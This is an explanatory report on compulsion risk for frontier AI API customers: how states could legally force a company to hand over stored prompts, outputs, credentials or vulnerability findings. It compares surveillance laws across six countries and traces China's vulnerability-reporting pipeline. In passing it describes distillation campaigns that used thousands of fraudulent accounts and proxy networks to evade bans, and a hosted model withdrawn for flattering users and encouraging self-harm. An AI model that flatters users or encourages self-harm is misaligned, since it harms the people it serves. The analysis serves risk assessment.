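# Judging whether a state could later compel a customer of a frontier AI model API

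## What a government could make an API customer do

Compulsion risk is the chance that a state legally forces a customer of an AI model API to use its access to provide or do something harmful, combined with the harm that would follow. A customer can pose this risk even if it bought access for ordinary commercial reasons, told the truth about itself when it signed up and has followed every rule since, because it may be subject to laws that let a government demand its data, findings or help.

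The worry is about the most capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, where "general-purpose" means able to perform many kinds of task. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Its abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

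Providers, the companies that run frontier models, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's software sends a question or a document (the prompt) over the internet, and the provider's machines run the model and send back an answer. Each request carries an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. "Customer" means the company that holds the account, not the people who use what it builds.

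### Renting and owning

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, gave an early account of why this arrangement matters for safety. The user never possesses the model, so the developer can set rules for its use, monitor that use and block people who break the rules. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit request rates, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy.

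*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI has had different degrees of control over its hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published, because nothing reliably stops people from running and sharing the copies they already have.

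Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disabled two of its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving a US directive in June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from using them, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from this that an administrative order can end commercial access to a frontier model at any time and without notice.

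A provider can end access quickly, but each power on Toh and Jain's list acts on the model or the account, not on files on the customer's own disk. A government can therefore keep demanding retained material, meaning the outputs, findings and data that a customer still holds after losing access, for as long as the customer keeps it.

### Honest customers, dishonest customers and thieves

Compulsion gets confused with theft by a state and with customers who already have bad intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports an example of bad intent, in which three Chinese AI laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those users acted in bad faith from the first day, and they left traces: shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that matched the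 public profiles of laboratory staff. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists foreign intelligence operations that steal API credentials, such as those of the group Silk Typhoon, as a separate risk from governments that use regulation and security reviews to compel disclosure.

A compelled customer differs from both a malicious customer and a victim of theft. It has no bad intent to detect at the time of sale, and nobody has to break in later because the company itself gives the state access. It may also commit a crime by raising the alarm, which a theft victim is free to do. A provider that notices odd traffic will often be unable to tell which of the three cases it is seeing, and would probably revoke the key in any case. Compulsion differs in the evidence available beforehand, which is found more in laws and share registers than in the customer's conduct.

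Two invented customers, both honest today, serve as examples. Firm A is a code-security company in Singapore that uses a frontier model to look for flaws in source code its clients send, then reports what it finds. A company in China holds 60% of its shares. Firm B, a British software company with British owners, has built the model into a product it sells to other businesses.

OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply real companies like firm A, namely Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales are legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026), citing a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic would refuse to supply firm A. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes companies more than 50% owned from places such as China, on the ground that the law can compel them wherever they operate.

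### How the demand arrives

A standing duty is a legal obligation that always binds every company of a kind, even those no official has heard of. China's rules on software flaws include one. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a duty on network operators to report a flaw to an industry ministry platform within two days of discovering it. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* places the two-day duty on vendors, who must pass on all reports of flaws. The difference matters for firm A, which finds flaws in other companies' products. It is not obvious under either description that the duty binds a Singapore company at all.

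A specific order is a demand that a state addresses to one named company. It may come with a gag rule, which legally bars the company from telling anyone it received the order. Before making a sale, a provider can read a standing duty but not an order that hasn't been written yet, and because of a gag rule it may never learn of an order that already exists.

### Five things a state could demand

Most simply, a government could demand the customer's stored prompts and outputs. Firm A's archive would hold its clients' source code and the model's comments on it, and firm B's would hold whatever its users typed or uploaded. Ending access to the model would only stop the archive from growing, so the size of the loss depends on how much the customer has kept. Not all of that loss is due to the model, since firm A would hold its clients' code even if human reviewers did all the work. Bengio and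 colleagues define marginal risk as how much releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, the stored outputs add more risk than the prompts, which add rather little.

Cutting off access helps most when a government has obtained a customer's working credentials. Whoever holds firm A's key can query the model as if they were firm A, but once the provider revokes the key, they keep only the answers already collected. Officials might instead leave the key where it is and give firm A's staff a list of tasks to run. The requests would then come from the usual machines and look much more like ordinary business. Revoking the key ends firm A's part in the harm, but the state may still have access through other accounts. Anthropic describes a single proxy network, a reseller of disguised access, that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent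 accounts at once and replaced each one as it was banned.

A cut-off comes too late to protect findings, almost by definition. Firm A looks for flaws in software, some of them zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't had time to repair. A description of such a flaw can fit on a page, and nobody can take it back once an official has read it. The danger lasts until the software's maker writes a repair and its users install it. A state that learns of the flaw after that gains little, at least against anyone who has updated. A two-day reporting deadline will often fall before a repair is ready.

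A customer can also use outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Cutting off access stops the customer from collecting more outputs, but the customer can still use those already collected, and a trained copy works without access to the original. The customer is then close to owning the model rather than renting it. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

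It is less clear how useful an honest customer's archive would be for this purpose. Unlike normal traffic, the prompts in the three campaigns that Anthropic reported were highly repetitive and aimed at a few valuable skills, so a seized archive of everyday requests should make poorer training material than a purpose-built one. But coding was among the skills the laboratories wanted, and firm A's records would be almost entirely coding. Quantity is not much of a barrier either. The MiniMax campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's 3.4 million, but DeepSeek's involved just over 150,000, a number that a busy software product could plausibly pass in ordinary business.

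Finally, a state could demand changes to products built on the model. It might order firm B to send copies of its users' documents to a government server, or order firm A to leave a particular flaw out of its reports whenever its scanner finds one. If the provider cut off access, the parts of the product that call the model would stop working, but altered code already on users' machines would keep running, and the company could connect the product to a different model. The provider also could not see firm A carry out its order. The model would still find the flaw, and the provider's records would show that it had, but firm A would then remove the finding before reporting to the client.

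### From a law to a harm

The mere existence of a harsh law produces none of this. For a harm to occur, five conditions must hold together:

1. A law reaches the customer.
2. A standing duty or a specific order applies to it.
3. The customer complies.
4. The provider does not learn of it in time.
5. What the state obtains is useful.

The first condition can hold for firm A in two ways. Singapore's law binds the company directly. China's law binds its parent, which has 60% of the votes and can ordinarily choose the directors, so a Chinese demand might not name firm A and might instead reach it as an instruction from the parent. Firm B has no such second route, but it is still fully subject to British law. A provider that approves firm B because its owners are British is making a judgement about how Britain uses its powers, even if the provider doesn't realise it.

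A company can also contest an order, delay, or truthfully answer that it has already deleted the material. How far it resists presumably depends on the consequences of refusing, and on whether the people who would face them live within the state's reach.

The fourth condition means something different for each kind of demand. If officials have firm A's key, a provider that finds out after a week can still block any use of it after that. If they have the archive or the description of a flaw, finding out the next morning is too late. Distillation falls between the two. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. That is early for such cases, but MiniMax still got millions of exchanges. A gag rule directly affects this condition, because the customer is usually the only party that could have warned the provider.

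A government with a nearly equal model of its own gains little from using a customer's API key, though it may gain a great deal from someone else's source code. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. On those estimates, the key gives a state a lead of at most a year over what it could download. The value of firm A's findings and client files doesn't depend on that gap.

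All five conditions must hold for harm to occur, so the chance of harm is the chance of the first condition multiplied by the chance of each later one given those before it. A provider can lower the chance of harm by making any condition it can affect less likely.

### Four tools

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it does, before and during the sale. Jurisdiction scoring rates how easily a country can compel companies, given its law and practice. Contract terms commit the customer to steps that would limit the damage if a state compelled it, such as deleting outputs after a fixed period or giving notice of a demand where the law permits. Technical restrictions limit what an account can do, for instance by capping its requests or withholding the strongest model.

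The tools differ in what they reveal about an honest customer. KYC was developed to catch people who conceal something, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a way to verify the identity and intent of clients before granting access to sensitive services. Firm A would pass the check on intent, so only the ownership check would find anything, and the provider would then need some understanding of Chinese law to interpret the finding.

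Developers already combine some of these measures. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), combines secure API keys, KYC screening for users with high output needs, and caps on the number of requests. The paper scored the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

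## What the laws of different countries require

An ownership check on firm A would show that a Chinese parent holds 60% of its shares. The risk of compulsion then depends first on four Chinese statutes: the National Intelligence Law, the Counterespionage Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Other countries have their own versions, and the same questions apply to all of them: whom the law binds, what help officials can ask for, whether the company must keep the request secret, and whether a court can block it.

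### China's four laws

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017, and the country amended it the next year. Article 7, its best-known provision, requires "any organization or citizen" to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in Tanner's translation (*Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). They must also protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 8 commits the intelligence services to act lawfully and to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

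Article 14 lets the intelligence services call on this help. Tanner writes that officials "may demand" it, while the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* uses "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either. Articles 16 and 17 give officials specific powers to question people, examine their files, and commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings.

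Article 7 imposes a standing duty, and article 14 gives officials a basis for specific orders. Unlike China's rules on reporting software flaws, article 7 sets no deadline and names no recipient, so a company that wanted to comply without being asked would not know what to send or to whom. The company has little to do under article 7 until an official requests something under article 14.

China's intelligence law does not define "organisation". A draft of May 2017 named companies and social groups, but the final text does not. Tanner reads the deletion as a softening, though one that may bring foreign businesses little relief, since officials can still approach their staff as individuals. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from Sweden's national centre for research on China, concludes instead that the legislature seems to have left the word unqualified so that it would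 cover every type of organisation. The second reading is the safer assumption for a provider, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense of the word.

As written, the law makes refusing difficult. Tanner finds no clause that lets anyone decline a question or a request, no procedure for suspending an improper demand, and nothing on how to sue. Companies may complain when officials exceed their powers, but perhaps only to the agency that sent the officials. Officials can detain people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and because the law does not define obstruction, a company cannot tell whether a polite refusal would count.

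The Counterespionage Law is more explicit. Under the 2014 text, as reproduced by China Justice Observer (2020), organisations must give investigators the information they want and "may not refuse to do so". This power looks narrower, because officials must be investigating espionage. But China revised the law in 2023, and according to the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the revision widened the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to anything that bears on national security interests, including ordinary documents and data. Firm A's description of a flaw in widely used software could plausibly fall under the wider definition.

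China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to cooperate with the police and the state security services. Tanner thought it could be the heavier burden for technology companies, because it gives officials much more specific access to corporate networks, including proprietary code and data that companies must store in China. An amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party (article 3, in a translation hosted by NIAID, a US health research institute).

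DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* described the draft as a possible step towards limiting the Intelligence Law. Under the draft, officials who wanted a company's data would have to go through "strict approval procedures", and the company would then have to cooperate. The law that China enacted in 2021 kept both requirements in article 35, and article 48 added fines for companies that refuse. The law does not require approval from a court.

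### The dispute over article 7

Tanner's argument about the Intelligence Law depends on a comparison with the 2014 Counterespionage Law. The earlier law required organisations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the later one requires them to help China's own services gather intelligence. Tanner describes this as a move from defence to offence. The text also does not limit what the services gather. Articles 2 to 4 describe intelligence work as collecting open or secret information, at home or abroad, to serve almost any national interest, including the sustainable development of the economy. On this reading, officials could ask firm A's parent for the source code of firm A's clients for purely commercial reasons.

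Jeremy Daum, in a 2024 essay for the website China Law Translate, disputes nearly every step. Daum argues that it is far from clear that the drafters of article 7 meant to make anyone actively gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since penalties apply only to obstruction. The phrase "according to law" also brings in other statutes, perhaps including China's law on personal information. Article 11, the best guide to what the services are supposed to collect, concerns stopping or punishing conduct that endangers national security and involves foreign groups, which sounds more like counterintelligence than industrial espionage.

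Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended China's National Intelligence Law in the Financial Times, writing that article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that there is a bloody history behind the idea that ordinary Chinese citizens should defend national security from unspecified threats. Zhang Yesui, the vice-minister of foreign affairs, gave the government's position in a Financial Times report. He acknowledged that organisations and citizens have to assist intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to obey local law strictly when they operate abroad. That assurance to foreigners is a policy, which a later official could change without amending any law.

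Daum's point about the wording of article 11 of the Intelligence Law is good, and Tanner's broad reading does not really address it. But article 10 allows the intelligence services to use whatever means they need, at home and abroad, so the text can support either reading. Daum's point about enforcement applies only to the Intelligence Law, because the Data Security Law imposes fines on companies that refuse to hand over data.

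This disagreement may not matter much. In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, Daum grants that a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services whatever article 7 means. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, goes further in remarks quoted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, arguing that law does not constrain the state and that the state can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution. Carlsson agrees that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that refusing is difficult more because of power relations and custom than because of any statute.

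The experts disagree about what the wording of article 7 means, but they largely agree about what would happen to a company in China that refused a state demand. A provider that turns such a customer away because of article 7 is probably right that the state could compel it, but the article is a weak reason for thinking so. A gentler article 7 would therefore not reassure anyone who accepts Clarke's view, and the absence of a similar article from another country's laws is little reassurance either.

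### How far the Chinese laws reach firm A

Everything so far concerns companies in China, but firm A is in Singapore. The telecoms company Huawei has argued for years over whether Chinese law reaches companies abroad. It paid the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun for a 37-page opinion, which it submitted to US regulators. The opinion held that the Intelligence Law has no jurisdiction over Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Huawei then paid the London firm Clifford Chance to review the opinion. According to Clarke, as reported in Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, the review generally agreed with it. Clarke wrote more than ten pages on the Zhong Lun opinion and did not find it convincing.

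The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups could be subject to the law. The firm cautioned that it had relied on a literal reading of an English translation under principles of international law, not on how a Chinese court would interpret the text. Carlsson reaches much the same conclusion. A company's nationality usually follows its parent's seat, and nothing in the law prevents it from covering a whole corporate group. A foreign company's Chinese branch has to comply but its foreign parent does not, while a Chinese parent's foreign subsidiaries may also be covered.

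The law is therefore unsettled for firm A, but the state could still put pressure on it through its parent. Carlsson points out that if the managers in Singapore object to an instruction, the parent can replace them with Chinese citizens, who have a personal duty to cooperate wherever they live. Managers of any nationality may also be open to pressure if they have relatives or property in China. Anthropic says it refuses majority-owned subsidiaries because the law can compel them wherever they operate. That reason is stronger if "the law" means pressure through the parent rather than article 7 applied directly in Singapore.

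Firm A's directors would have a reason to resist this route, and a justification for doing so, because handing over clients' source code could breach the firm's contracts and perhaps Singapore law. Replacing the directors takes time and leaves a trace in the company register, where a provider could see it. The state could avoid leaving that trace by privately telephoning a manager with parents in Shenzhen to apply pressure.

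Firm B could also be partly subject to Chinese law, despite its British ownership, if it opened an office in Shanghai. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that China's laws may compel Chinese nationals employed by US firms, and that warning would apply equally to firm B's staff there. CNA, an American research organisation, adds that the laws can be used to justify access to data or encryption keys held by foreign firms with operations in China. Firm B's exposure would depend on what its Shanghai engineers could access.

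### The United States, with section 702 expired

The best-known American counterpart is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification describing how agencies would choose targets and handle what they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviewed the certification and could approve it for up to a year. The government could then send communications companies directives requiring their help.

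Congress let section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they run out, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year in March. Agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) noted in July that nobody had yet tested this theory in court. In a close precedent, after an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court held that directives issued under that law remained in force and that it could still enforce them.

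As of November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing to renew the section before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to do it through the annual defence bill. If nothing passes, the government will generally need a separate order for each target after March, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

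A Section 702 directive can be worded as broadly as anything in Chinese law, but it compels help for a narrower purpose. One from this period told a company to provide immediately "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to acquire communications within an approved certification. It did not require the company to support intelligence work in general. Section 702 would not have entitled officials to demand a code-security firm's unpublished list of software flaws.

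The company that received that directive refused to comply, arguing that for some of the services involved it was not a communications provider as the law defined the term. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of US court cases, records that the surveillance court agreed in 2022 and modified the directive, and that an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The appeals judges noted that Congress could update the definition. In April 2024 Congress extended it to many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so a company in the same position today would probably lose.

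Refusing to cooperate without going to court is expensive. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of section 702, points out that the court can use fines of $250,000 a day or more to compel a company to comply.

A different statute covers stored data. Its text on govinfo lets criminal investigators obtain some of this data with a court order if they offer "specific and articulable facts" indicating that it is relevant, and the company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. Investigators usually need a warrant for the content of messages. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that such demands cover data in a company's possession, custody or control, wherever the company stores it. This can apply to a foreign company with enough business in the United States, so firm B might face an American demand for documents on a server in Manchester. The Act also allows the United States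 to make agreements with other countries that let each side's authorities send orders directly to companies in the other. Britain and Australia have each signed one.

The FBI can also send national security letters, which demand certain customer records without a judge's prior approval and often forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. *18 U.S.C. § 3511 Judicial Review of Requests For Information* (vLex, 2023) allows the recipient to ask a federal court to modify a letter or set it aside.

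### Britain, Australia, India and Russia

Firm B's home law is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It applies to "telecommunications operators", a term that section 261 extends beyond telephone companies to services that help people create, manage or store communications. A product in which business users write and share documents may well qualify. Under section 253, a minister can give such a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to carry out warrants, including by removing encryption it applied itself.

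Section 252 lets the minister issue national security notices, which require an operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever specified steps the minister considers necessary for national security. These can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. Of the democracies' powers discussed here, this one is closest to China's article 14, but its safeguards differ. The steps must be proportionate, a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve the notice before it takes effect, and the company can ask for a review. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

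Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 created two kinds of compulsory notice. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it can already give, and the head of an intelligence or police agency can issue one without a judge. A technical capability notice requires the company to build something new, and both the attorney-general and the communications minister must agree to it. The permitted help includes installing software and altering a service, so officials could in principle order changes to firm B's product. They may not require a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology and not just a particular target. Unauthorised disclosure can bring five years in prison. The Act applies to foreign companies whose online services have even one user in Australia.

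In India, section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 allows the central government or a state government to order the interception or decryption of information on any computer, for reasons that include security, public order and the investigation of crime. Whoever is in charge of the computer must give technical help or risk up to seven years in prison. The accompanying 2009 rules require secrecy. Under them, a senior civil servant approves orders and a committee of other civil servants reviews them, so a judge becomes involved only if somebody goes to court.

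Russia's 1995 law on its Federal Security Service (FSB) requires communications companies to install equipment and software at the FSB's request. Amendments in 2016 required messaging and other online services to store the content of messages for up to six months and to give the FSB what it needs to decode them. Interception requires a court order, but officers do not have to show it to the company, so the company has no way to check the order and little basis for contesting it.

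### Six countries side by side

| Country | Trigger | Scope of the help | Secrecy | Independent review | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Intelligence work, which the law does not define; espionage and criminal inquiries | General "support, assistance, and cooperation"; data; network access | Yes | No court approval; no stated way to suspend a demand | Citizens anywhere; foreign subsidiaries disputed |
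| Russia | Security and criminal inquiries | Installed equipment, stored messages, decryption | Yes | Court order for interception, which the company need not see | Foreign online services with users in Russia |
| India | Security, public order, crime and other listed grounds | Interception, decryption, technical help | Yes | Civil servants only, unless a party sues | Mainly computers in India |
| United States | Approved foreign-intelligence certification (existing directives only); criminal inquiries | Communications and stored data | Usual for intelligence demands | Court approves rules or orders; companies can challenge | Data held anywhere by companies under US jurisdiction |
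| United Kingdom | National security; serious crime | Interception, decryption; any "specified steps" for security | Yes | Judicial commissioner approves beforehand | Capability notices can go to foreign companies |
| Australia | Security; serious crime | Technical help, including changes to products, without systemic weakness | Yes | None beforehand for assistance notices; courts afterwards | Foreign companies with users in Australia |

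### Whether court review makes the difference

People who object to singling out China often reply that democracies compel companies too, and some commentators have called the CLOUD Act an American parallel to the Intelligence Law. As far as the statutes go, this is correct. All six countries can compel companies and require them to keep it secret. The British and Australian laws also expressly provide for changes to a company's systems, which the American statutes described above do not. A provider that refused every customer whose government had such a law would have almost no customers.

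Democracies often have independent review, published limits and a right to refuse in court, but the table does not divide neatly into democracies and other states. India is a democracy, and its section 69 involves no judge at the outset. In Australia, an agency head can issue an assistance notice alone. Russia's law requires a court order for interception, which makes it look better on paper than India's, though few people who know both countries would take that comparison at face value.

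Published limits are also less reliable than they seem. The surveillance court's orders are classified, and the March 2026 order that allows surveillance under section 702 to continue had apparently still not been published when the Congressional Research Service wrote in late June. That month, two senior senators urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap left by the expired statute.

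The evidence is strongest for the right to refuse. In 2022 a company challenged a section 702 directive in court and won, though about two years later Congress changed the definition its argument relied on. Tanner also contrasts Chinese law, which does not address lawsuits, with the many suits companies have brought in the United States against intelligence demands and their gag rules. Companies can also lose, as Yahoo did in the 2008 case. A right to contest an order still makes the third condition for harm, that the customer complies, less likely to hold, and it can narrow what the state obtains.

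Court review does not address the fourth condition, that the provider fails to find out in time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) became public only in August 2023, with the company's name redacted. If that company had been using a frontier model, the firm that sold it access would not have known the case existed. A judge also decides whether an order is lawful, not whether it is harmless, so an order approved after a careful hearing exposes stored prompts as much as one issued without a hearing.

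The law supports treating firms A and B differently, but for a narrower reason than that China has an intelligence law. Firm B's government must persuade a judicial commissioner before it serves a notice, and firm B can contest the notice. Chinese law as written gives the people who control firm A no comparable protection, and they probably have even less in practice.

### How often governments use these powers

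The text of a law shows a provider what officials may do, but not how often they do it. For example, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that roughly 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702, a figure nobody could have worked out from the statute. Collection continued after the statute expired.

Even less is known about how China uses its law. Neither Tanner nor Carlsson gives a count of requests under article 14, and the article's text does not show how often officials use it. The text of the British power to order "specified steps" does not show this either. To compare the two powers as threats to a customer's data, a provider would need to know how many companies have received such requests or orders, what kind of companies they were, and how many refused.

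## Recorded cases of states compelling companies

The best-documented case of a state compelling companies to share what they know is China's rule on software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Some of the bodies that receive the reports publish lists of their members, so outsiders can trace much of what happens after a company files one. Specific orders are harder to study, because the public usually learns of them only through a leak, a lawsuit or a visible change to a product.

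### China's 48-hour rule

The industry ministry, the police ministry and the internet regulator issued the rules in July 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes the gap the rules closed. The government already ran databases of flaws, but it received only what people chose to send. It missed flaws that companies found in their own products and flaws that outside researchers reported to the companies privately, sometimes for money.

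On Cary and Del Rosso's reading, a company doing business in China must now report flaws in both the products it makes and the products it uses. That would cover both the network operators Chambers describes and the vendors The Record describes. Independent researchers have no express duty to report to the ministry, but they may not publish a flaw before a repair exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. This leaves them little choice but to tell the company that owns the product, which then has 48 hours to tell the ministry.

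Companies must also log the reports they receive and keep the logs for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. An official who suspects a company of withholding information could presumably ask to see the logs. The fines are modest. The law firm Garrigues puts the maximum fine for a supplier that fails to repair or report a flaw at 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000.

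### Where a report goes

Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed the route from the rules, the databases' own documents and their membership lists:

1. The company files the flaw on the industry ministry's platform, which has separate databases for general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology used by the government, connected vehicles and mobile apps.
2. The ministry shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to computer emergencies.
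3. CNCERT/CC adds it to a database of its own, the China National Vulnerability Database, and distributes the data to partner organisations.
4. The partners receive it. They include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which is an intelligence service, as well as Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches "attack and defense".

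The rules require the industry ministry to share reports with the police and with CNCERT/CC, and the membership lists show who the partners are. Cary and Del Rosso infer that some partners use the reported flaws to break into other people's systems. They argue that organisations with ties to hacking would be negligent to ignore such reports. They also cite a 2022 Microsoft report, which found Chinese groups using more zero-day flaws and called the new rules a likely cause, though they concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as a finding that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

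Nobody outside the system seems to know how quickly a report moves along this route. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in to the industry ministry's platform, and Cary and Del Rosso could say only that the ministry shares a report "at some point". They cite figures from the security company Mandiant that put the time between the report of a flaw and its repair at about nine days in 2018 and 2019. A company that reported at the 48-hour limit would therefore leave the state about seven days before the repair. An intelligence officer would have most of a week to use the flaw if the ministry took one day to pass the report on, but would usually be too late if it took a fortnight.

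Some of the figures suggest that the ministry does not reliably pass reports of flaws to the makers of the affected products. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, from 2018 to 2020. In 2022 it published ten. The database now waits for a repair before publishing, so if the ministry had passed the reports to the makers, the flaws should have appeared once the repairs came out. Slow repairs could explain part of the drop, but they would have to be very slow to explain all of it. At least one foreign company also told Cary and Del Rosso that it submitted flaws in its own products to the ministry and received no reports from other researchers in return.

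Cary and Del Rosso also make a defensive case for the system. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a repair exists, which would give China an advantage over the United States, where reporting is voluntary. The same report can help both an attacker and a defender. The documented part of the route is probably enough for a provider judging compulsion risk, because a company's description of an unrepaired flaw reaches an office of an intelligence service without anyone issuing an order.

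### Companies that supply flaws by quota

The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database, which private companies can join as "technical support units". Top-tier members must employ at least 20 researchers who look for flaws, and must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Membership grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Adding up the minimum requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

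That total is based on the membership conditions, not a count of flaws received, so it would be too high if many members missed their quotas. Joining is also voluntary, so this is not compulsion. But the list of members is public, and a provider could check it for firm A's parent. If the parent were listed, the provider would know that it had agreed to supply an intelligence service with flaws every year, which is far more specific than knowing that article 7 exists.

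Leaked files provide most of the public evidence that the Chinese state may also obtain software flaws through hacking contests. In 2017 China stopped its security researchers from travelling to foreign contests, and later set up its own, including the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) describes chat records, apparently from the Chinese security company i-Soon, in which employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-day flaws found at the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the records, judged the contest to be a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

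### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

In China's best-known enforcement of its reporting rules, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a severe flaw in Log4j, a free and very widely used logging program. Chen Zhaojun, an Alibaba Cloud engineer, found the flaw and told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. By most other countries' standards, that was the right organisation to tell. Data Center Dynamics' *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspends Alibaba Cloud partnership* reports that the ministry heard about the flaw from a third party.

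The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on security threats, after which it would decide whether to resume. The 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, reported the suspension, citing a ministry notice. Foreign outlets differ slightly on what Alibaba Cloud did wrong. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reports that the company failed to tell the government first, while The Hindu reports that it failed to tell the government immediately. The difference matters because the 48-hour rule, as summarised above, does not stop a company from telling the maker before it tells the state.

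The penalty was light for a company of that size, and none of these accounts mentions a fine. The case matters mainly because the ministry punished Alibaba Cloud for not reporting a flaw in Log4j, software the company did not make. Cary and Del Rosso tentatively conclude that the duty to report also covers people who find flaws in other companies' code, and finding such flaws is most of a code-security company's work.

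### If firm A's parent used the model

Suppose that firm A's parent makes network software in China and uses firm A's API access to check its own products. If the model finds a flaw on Monday morning that would let a stranger take over a customer's machine, the parent must report it by Wednesday morning. The duty begins when the flaw is discovered, so it applies even if no official knows that the parent has access to a frontier model or asks it for anything. The published summaries mention no exception for flaws that a machine finds, so a better model would give the parent more to report.

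The same deadline would apply if the parent tested a foreign email program that it only used. The ministry might then learn of a flaw affecting companies worldwide before the program's maker did, because the parent has a legal deadline for telling the ministry but none for telling a foreign maker.

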